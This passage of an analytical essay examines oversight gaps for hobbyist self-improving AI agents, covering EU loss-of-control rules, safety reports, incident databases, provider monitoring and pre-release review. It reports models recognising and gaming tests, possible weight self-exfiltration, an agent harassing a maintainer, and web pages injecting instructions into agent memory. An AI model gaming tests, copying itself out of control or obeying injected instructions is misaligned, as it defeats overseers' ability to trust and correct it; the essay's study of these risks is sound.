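The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that its signatories must always assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The capabilities it lists for companies to consider include self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research. Companies have to describe their assessments to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, for example, the company should send a first report within five days of finding out.

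The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, so Claire, whose training run was tiny, has nothing to report under it. The chapter requires companies to consider how people will use a model, including with tools and scaffolds. A careful company might therefore test its model in published self-improving scaffolds, but the Code doesn't oblige it to search for them.

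The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February, covers a wider range of evidence. More than 100 experts contributed. They reviewed existing research rather than testing models themselves, so their conclusions can be no more reliable than the studies available. They thought current systems did not yet have the abilities needed for people to lose control of them, but that some of those abilities were improving. They also found models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, which makes reassuring results less trustworthy. The report appeared nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic, and an annual review will often be out of date in this field.

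In the United States, CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. It deals mainly with security and identity, such as how a website can identify an agent and whoever it is acting for. A standard like that could have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who was running the agent that attacked him. But it would be voluntary, and somebody who wants to harass people anonymously won't adopt it.

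OpenAI argues in its report that laboratories should have to track and publish signs of self-improvement. This requirement would make companies easier to compare, since they would no longer choose which figures to share, but it would still cover only laboratories.

### Deployed agents and the harm they do

The AI Agent Index, which academics at several universities compile, describes prominent agents already in use, based on public documents and correspondence with their developers. The 2025 edition covers 30 agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no sign of testing by outsiders for 23. This shows how little developers disclose, but not how dangerous their agents are, since a company may test carefully and publish nothing.

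The Index favours well-known products, mostly from companies. OpenClaw would have been too obscure to qualify in its first month. Thousands of people may be running an agent by the time it is prominent enough for the next edition.

The incident databases record harm rather than products. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it, relying mainly on news articles and other published accounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to find and group news stories about AI from around the world.

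This skews the record towards harm that journalists find interesting. An agent's public attack on a software volunteer makes a good story, but wrong advice to a pensioner probably doesn't, even if the agent sends the same advice to a thousand other people. Some victims never learn that AI was involved. A rising count may also mean only that newspapers are covering AI more. Journalists rarely report whether the agent had modified itself, so the databases can't show whether self-improving agents cause more harm than others.

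Lists of security flaws cover hobby projects much better. Researchers can register a flaw in almost any published program, and they registered several in OpenClaw. But each entry describes one defect and the versions that have it, so an agent that is good at fraud because its author designed it well would not be listed for that ability.

### Who tracks what individuals publish?

No safety institute, evaluator or regulator has publicly taken on the job of tracking the self-improving agents that individuals publish on GitHub, Hugging Face or the research paper archive arXiv. An intelligence agency or a company may do so privately.

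Researchers do collect these designs for other purposes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* and similar reviews describe dozens, but they mainly cover papers, so they can easily miss a hobbyist who publishes only code. GitHub ranks projects by popularity and scans for malware. arXiv's moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but not whether what it describes would be safe to build.

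The table shows what each measure examines and whether it would register a change that Claire made to her scaffold.

| Measure | What it examines | Would it register a change to Claire's scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A model in a scaffold that METR chooses | No |
| AISI's self-replication tests | A model in the testers' scaffold | No |
| AI R&D indices and thresholds | A company's models and its own research | No |
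| EU Code of Practice | Companies with the most powerful models | Only if a company chose to test her scaffold |
| AI Agent Index | Prominent agents and what their developers disclose | Only if the agent became well known |
| Incident databases | Harm that somebody has reported | Only after harm, and rarely in any detail |
| Lists of security flaws | Defects in published code | Only if it created a defect that somebody found |

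The emphasis on models is reasonable up to a point. A scaffold can only improve a weak model so much, and evaluators who test one model learn something about every agent built on it. Developers also call thousands of projects self-improving, and most of them barely work. Examining each would waste experts' time, and developers might stop publishing harmless work if they thought a government was watching.

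An easier approach would be to watch for agents that are growing in popularity. OpenClaw's rise was publicly visible on GitHub in January 2026, so an institute could have identified it within days and tested it with the best available model. This approach would miss an agent that is dangerous with only ten users, but it would have caught the best-known hobby agent so far. It would also take little work, since only a few hobby projects a year attract that much attention.

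### What a model's provider can see

The company that supplies the model often knows more about a hobby project than any regulator does. How much it knows depends on where the model runs.

If Claire runs open weights on her own computer, the company that trained them receives no information about how she uses them. If she rents a machine, the rental company knows her account, payments and hours of use, but doesn't normally read what her agent is doing. Most of the monitoring described in this section happens before models like hers are released, and nobody monitors what her copy does afterwards.

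Suppose Walter switches his agent to a company's hosted model instead. Each time the agent calls the model, the scaffold has to send the instructions, the recent history and any files the agent is working on. When the agent rewrites itself, those files include its own source code. The provider therefore receives much of the design in pieces, even if Walter never publishes it. The provider can also see how many requests the agent makes and when, so an agent that works on itself all night is fairly easy to notice.

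A provider can see this without noticing it. Providers receive too many requests for people to read, and use automatic checks for particular kinds of misuse, such as writing malware. A request to improve a Python program's search tool looks like ordinary work, even if the program itself sent it. The provider sees the agent's test scores only if the scaffold includes them in a request, and doesn't see anything the agent does on Walter's computer without consulting the model. Some business customers can also arrange for the provider not to keep their requests.

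After release, each user normally connects the agent through their own account with the provider. Walter can't see what those copies are doing or cut them off, but the provider can tell that thousands of accounts are sending nearly identical instructions. It could estimate how far the agent has spread, notice if many copies began behaving badly, and cut them off. Walter can make this easier by having the agent include its name and version in every request, which would also help the provider find copies that still had a known flaw. Users could remove this information, but most would have no reason to.

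## Should a developer consult before release, and in what form?

Nobody is likely to examine Claire's agent before she publishes it unless she arranges a review. Whether she should depends mostly on the project. A developer who has given a chatbot a folder of notes needs a friend's opinion at most, but one whose agent has improved enormously for reasons she can't explain shouldn't rely on her own judgement alone. Claire also has to choose what to disclose, because emailing a summary to one person and uploading all the code have very different consequences.

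### What a release adds

Claire might say that criminals already have agents, so hers makes no difference. This is an argument about marginal risk, like Kilcher's defence of GPT-4chan. Smith and colleagues cite work that says many harms stem less from openness than from how capable and widely available AI models are, since people also misuse companies' closed products on a large scale. They conclude that open models should be compared with closed alternatives and existing technologies. This comparison is fair to open-source developers, whose critics sometimes blame them for everything a tool can do.

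The comparison also depends on whose abilities the release would change. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An original idea mostly helps experts who would not quite have thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, since an expert could write it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. An intelligence service would gain little from Claire's code, but a fraudster who can follow installation instructions might gain a lot. If she adds a one-click installer, fraudsters with less skill can use it too.

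Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard two common excuses: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Glover rejected a similar question about the scientist who takes a weapons job, but it works better here because small additions accumulate. If each of 100 releases makes fraud 1% easier than the one before, fraud ends up about 2.7 times as easy, although every developer could truthfully call their own contribution tiny. Harmless work would still be acceptable under this test. For example, if ten note-taking tools are already public, there would be no harm in everyone in the field feeling free to publish another.

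### Three kinds of information hazard

A developer can spread a dangerous idea without publishing any code. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person could develop. He also describes attention hazards, in which somebody increases a risk by singling out an especially effective possibility among many already public.

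Claire's code would be a data hazard if it were dangerous. The principle that makes the agent improve would be an idea hazard, and withholding the code wouldn't remove that hazard. A post announcing that only one of twenty published designs works would be an attention hazard, even if it contained nothing new.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer who announces that her AI agent is too dangerous to describe may therefore do more harm than one who says nothing. Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information usually far outweigh the risks.

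Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, takes nearly the opposite view. Far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so Leake expects almost any published idea to help the first group more. Leake therefore wants safety researchers to share ideas only in private, with people they trust. Even if an idea is already public, Leake argues, drawing more attention to it can make things worse. But Leake admits there is no system for sharing ideas privately, and suggests that researchers keep theirs to themselves.

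Several commenters on Leake's post thought this would harm safety research more than it would slow progress in capabilities. One estimated that at least ten times as many people work on AI capabilities as on safety. Even if every safety researcher moved to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%, whereas ending publication might halve the speed of safety research. A reply pointed out that an idea can matter more than the number of people behind it. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which turned awkward text predictors into a popular product.

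Other commenters said that AI researchers have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones work. This is a good reason not to worry about speculation on a forum, but it is less reassuring for Claire, because if she has tested her agent properly, her results contain that information.

### What an outsider can notice

Claire knows her agent better than anyone else does, but the harm it does to strangers depends on things she may know little about, such as whether a bank would notice an agent emptying an account. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, though he knew there was no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect researchers to publish flaws. A developer who has spent years in open source may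 similarly take its customs for granted, so she should ask someone outside it.

If the agent is really new, nobody will be an expert on it, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may only give the developer false confidence. But a fraud investigator can recognise a promising method of fraud without understanding how the agent improves itself. Claire should give more weight to a specific warning than to a general assurance.

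An outsider also has no pride in the work. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom writes that scholars are very likely to be biased towards promoting their own fields. He describes letting outsiders help decide which research to encourage as one possible response, but does not settle on it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he notes that programmers contribute to open source partly to demonstrate their skill, which can raise their market value. A hobbyist who has achieved a large gain has this motive even if she gives the agent away.

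Reviewers have biases of their own, including one toward caution. People may blame a reviewer who approves a harmful agent, but hardly anyone will notice a useful agent that was never released because the reviewer was too cautious. Claire can partly correct for this by asking reviewers what could go wrong and how to test for it, instead of asking for permission.

Consulting people before release can also give them time to prepare defences. Open-source developers often argue that publication is itself a warning. This is usually true of software flaws, because a programmer can often repair the flaw within weeks and send the repair to everyone. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, which a software update can't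 change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy, because it leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth.

A private warning avoids most of this problem because it reaches the defenders first. It will sometimes be unnecessary, since a large platform with its own AI researchers may already know about the danger, but Claire only has to send an email. If she has also built a tool that detects her agent's messages, she shouldn't publish it straight away. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that discarding the articles its detector caught left ones that were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of a detector can filter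 an agent's messages in the same way.

The argument from fairness is that the people who will receive the agent's emails should have some say in whether it is released. Consulting a safety institute does little to give them that say, because its staff don't represent them. If the agent will send changes to open-source projects, Claire could ask a volunteer maintainer such as Scott Shambaugh. One maintainer can't consent on behalf of the others, but is likely to think of problems that wouldn't occur to someone who has only sent changes.

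### Authority and power

Some developers will object that nobody gave these reviewers any authority. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz as writing that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, and so tend to see publication as a danger. An evaluator who works all day with confidential models may well come to think this way, and a hobbyist cannot appeal the advice.

This is a good reason not to give reviewers a veto, but a developer who only asks for advice still makes the decision. Claire can say at the start that she will decide for herself, and ask for the reviewer's reasons in writing. She may still feel pressure if the reviewer is well known and likely to criticise her in public. That is a real drawback, though people who think a release is dangerous are entitled to say so.

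The reviewer may also have ties to a large AI company. Smith and colleagues argue that a few powerful organisations have too much influence over what counts as open or responsible, and that their definitions reflect their own values and interests. A company might sincerely believe that amateurs shouldn't release agents and also profit if they don't. It might also use Claire's design. She should ask reviewers who pays them, consult at least one who has no ties to such companies, and show a company only what it needs to see, though she will have to tell it something if the danger comes from its model.

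Some also worry that caution about openness will leave AI in the hands of a few organisations. Krakovna (2016) writes in *Clopen AI* that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Elon Musk defended the founding of OpenAI on similar grounds, saying that the best protection was to give AI to as many people as possible.

In his paper on openness, Bostrom agrees that sharing code and ideas makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but he worries about other effects. Developers who all have the same algorithms will be closer together, so the leader would fall behind if it took six months to build a way of controlling its system, or if it used a safe version that ran a hundred times more slowly. Openness may not even prevent a small group from gaining power. If the last step to superintelligence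 is a single idea added to public knowledge, a "guy in a garage" could be the one who has it. And if everybody's systems are copies of one design, they may all have the same flaw, so they can't be relied on to restrain one another.

Bostrom prefers partial openness, in which developers share their safety methods and goals and let outsiders help with safety work. His paper is about superintelligence, and most hobby agents have no effect on who controls that. Showing an agent to two people for two weeks doesn't concentrate power, but a law that forced every hobbyist to get approval from a panel of large companies would. The objection about concentrating power is therefore a much stronger argument against compulsory review than against asking for advice.

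### Leaks, delay and careless developers

A reviewer can leak the design, and somebody who has read it can't forget it. The strength of this objection depends on what Claire would do otherwise. If she is about to publish the code, a leak will rarely do more harm than publication would. It may give criminals a short head start, but that isn't a good reason to keep the design from a reviewer. If she would otherwise keep the agent private, each reviewer adds a risk. In that case she should consult only if she needs help, for example because the agent has revealed a weakness that other people could find.

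Consultation also delays useful work. If attackers are uploading malicious skills every day, a developer who has built a scanner that catches them shouldn't spend a month looking for reviewers. She can ask a colleague to check it that afternoon, then publish it in the evening. Most other developers can prevent a long delay by giving the reviewer a deadline. Two weeks is a short wait for an agent that took six months to build, although it may seem long to a developer who expects a rival to publish first.

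Consulting before release can protect users even if careless developers never ask anyone and the burden falls on the people who least need supervision. Careful developers do lose some time and attention, but they also make mistakes, especially about their own work. If Claire's agent has a flaw that leaks passwords, fixing it protects her users whether or not anyone else fixes theirs.

### What a developer can still undo

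Claire can disclose her agent in several ways, and some of them leave her more able to change her mind.

| Form | What other people get | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Private technical summary | Results and a general description, for a few named people | Nearly everything: she can still keep the agent private, but readers remember what they read |
| Public method without code | The idea, and evidence that it works | Nothing about the idea, but she can still withhold the code |
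| Code without the self-modifying part | The improved agent, in a version that no longer changes | Not the copies, but she can still withhold the part that makes improvements |
| Hosted access | Use of the agent on her server | Future use: she can shut the server down, but can't recall emails sent or money spent |
| Staged release | A weaker or restricted version first | The later stages, but not the versions people have already downloaded |
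| Full release | Everything | Almost nothing: she can publish warnings and corrections for people who look for them |

Publishing a method without its code is less cautious than it looks. Shevlane notes that under conference rules, researchers who publish a paper can demand only a citation and can't stop others from using its ideas. When he and Dafoe wrote in 2020, leaving out the code at least made a method harder for unskilled people to apply. Leaving it out is less of an obstacle now that a hobbyist can ask a coding agent to write the program from a clear description.

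Leaving out the self-modifying part works better for an agent that is useful without it. The developer publishes the best version her system has found, and testers can examine a program that will stay the same on every computer. Omitting the part offers more protection if it is new, because somebody can easily put a standard one back now that the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine is public.

Hosted access is the easiest form of release to reverse, but it costs the developer money and makes her responsible for her users' data. Outsiders also can't inspect the code, which open-source developers reasonably dislike. She could let a few independent researchers read it.

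A staged release is useful only if the developer watches what happens and is prepared to stop. She might first release an agent that drafts emails, then one that sends them after its owner approves, and release one that sends them unsupervised only if the earlier versions cause no trouble. She should decide beforehand what would count as trouble, because success will make it tempting to explain problems away.

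### How much review is worth arranging

A rough calculation can show when review is worth the effort. Let p be the chance that the agent has a serious problem its developer hasn't noticed, and c the chance that a reviewer would find it and she would act on the advice. H is the harm the problem would do after release, and u is the share of that harm she couldn't prevent by correcting or withdrawing the agent later. The expected harm that a review before release prevents is

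$$p\,c\,u\,H$$

The review is worth arranging if this is more than the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The values below are invented, and money is a poor measure of some of these harms.

| Project | p | c | u | H | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory add-on for a chatbot | 5% | 50% | 40% | $10,000 | $100 |
| Unattended agent with access to accounts | 20% | 50% | 60% | $500,000 | $30,000 |
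| Self-modifying agent with a large unexplained gain | 30% | 20% | 90% | $10 million | $540,000 |

A more severe harm raises H, and a release that is harder to reverse raises u. Novelty raises p, because nobody has discovered the usual mistakes, but it also lowers c, because the reviewer doesn't know what to look for either. The review in the last row is worth far more than those in the other rows, even though the reviewer is much less likely to help.

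Uncertainty about the harm also strengthens the case. The $10 million in the last row could be the average of a 90% chance of $100,000 and a 10% chance of $100 million. A developer who considered only the most likely outcome would set H at $100,000 and conclude that the review was worth a hundredth as much.

### Three projects

Suppose a developer has written an add-on that lets a chatbot keep notes about its user between conversations. Many public tools already do this, so releasing another adds almost no risk, and there is no secret to leak or dangerous capability to report. The user bears most of the risk and can delete the notes. The developer may still be too proud of the work to see its faults, but a friend who has built something similar can point them out in an hour.

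The friend should check whether the add-on stores private information in plain text and whether a web page could slip instructions into the notes. They should also repeat a few safety tests after the notes have accumulated, because the agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment became much more likely to write harmful code after it had stored lessons from ordinary tasks. The developer can then publish everything. Writing to a safety institute would waste the institute's time and needlessly delay the release.

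Consulting a knowledgeable peer is generally enough when similar tools are already public, the developer can explain how the program works, and mistakes will mostly affect users who can correct them. If any of these conditions isn't met, she should also consult someone who knows about the particular risk.

Suppose a developer, Walter, plans to release an agent that reads its owner's email, pays bills and answers strangers while the owner sleeps. Comparable agents already exist, so worries about leaks and concentrated power carry little weight, and Walter can show a reviewer all of his code. But he shouldn't assume that his release adds no risk, because an agent that is easier to install than its rivals will reach people who couldn't have set up the others.

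Walter should have a security specialist attack the agent through a test account with no real money in it. The specialist doesn't need an official position, so Walter can do this even though no institute has a mandate to review hobby agents. He should also show some of the agent's messages to someone who receives a lot of unsolicited email, out of fairness to the strangers who will get them. If the agent turns out to be very good at passing for human, he should tell the model's provider before release. A staged release suits this project well, starting with a version that asks its owner before it sends or spends anything. That step protects Walter's users even though careless developers will go on publishing agents without it.

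**A self-modifying agent with a large unexplained gain.** Suppose Claire's agent solved 20% of a set of programming tasks on Friday and 80% on Monday, with the model unchanged. The agent made hundreds of changes to itself, and she can't tell which of them made the difference. Luck and cheating are the most likely explanations, and a peer can test for both with new tasks and separate scoring. If the gain disappears, she has an ordinary agent and can treat it like Walter's.

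If the gain survives, nearly all the arguments for and against consulting become stronger. Claire can't predict whether the improvement will continue, and she has good reason to be excited about it. The design would be valuable to a large company, so she should worry more about leaks and about reviewers' ties to such companies. Publishing the design wouldn't address those worries, since it would give the design to the same companies and to everyone else. She should instead send a private summary of the results, without the method, to two or three people who don't all depend on the same company. She can disclose more if their answers show they need it.

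In the meantime she shouldn't publish the method, or even a version of the agent that can't modify itself, because a skilled reader might work out from the finished code what caused the gain. Waiting may delay something useful, perhaps for months. Once she and the reviewers understand the gain and have tested what the agent does with its new abilities, hosted access with self-modification switched off would be a sensible next step.

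### If nobody answers

Claire may send three careful messages and get no reply. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear for their reputations. Self-improving AI is surely one of those subjects, which is another reason not to take silence as a judgment of her work.

A developer who gets no reply can send one more, shorter message and then try people who are easier to reach. A freelance security tester will examine an agent for a fee, and a doctoral student may have more time than a professor. A friend in another line of work can at least ask the developer why she is so sure. Any of them can find a serious mistake without understanding every part of the system.

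A developer's next step depends on the project. The author of the memory add-on can publish without a reply. Walter can too, provided he first tests the agent as thoroughly as he can, starts with the version that asks for approval, and limits the number of users. Claire should keep her agent private while its gain remains large and unexplained.

Claire could object that this lets busy strangers block her work by ignoring her emails. Computer security researchers avoid that problem by setting publication deadlines, which put pressure on someone who can fix the flaw. But if Claire's agent has a dangerous ability, there may be nobody who can remove the danger, and publishing on a fixed date would only spread it.

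While she waits, she can try to explain the gain by undoing the agent's changes one at a time, and publish safety tests or other parts of the work that don't reveal the method. She can also reconsider every few months. If somebody else has published a similar design by then, releasing hers will add less risk, and people will have found some of the published design's faults. She shouldn't announce online that she has built something dangerous and that nobody will listen. This might finally get her a reply, but it would also tell everyone else what to look for.
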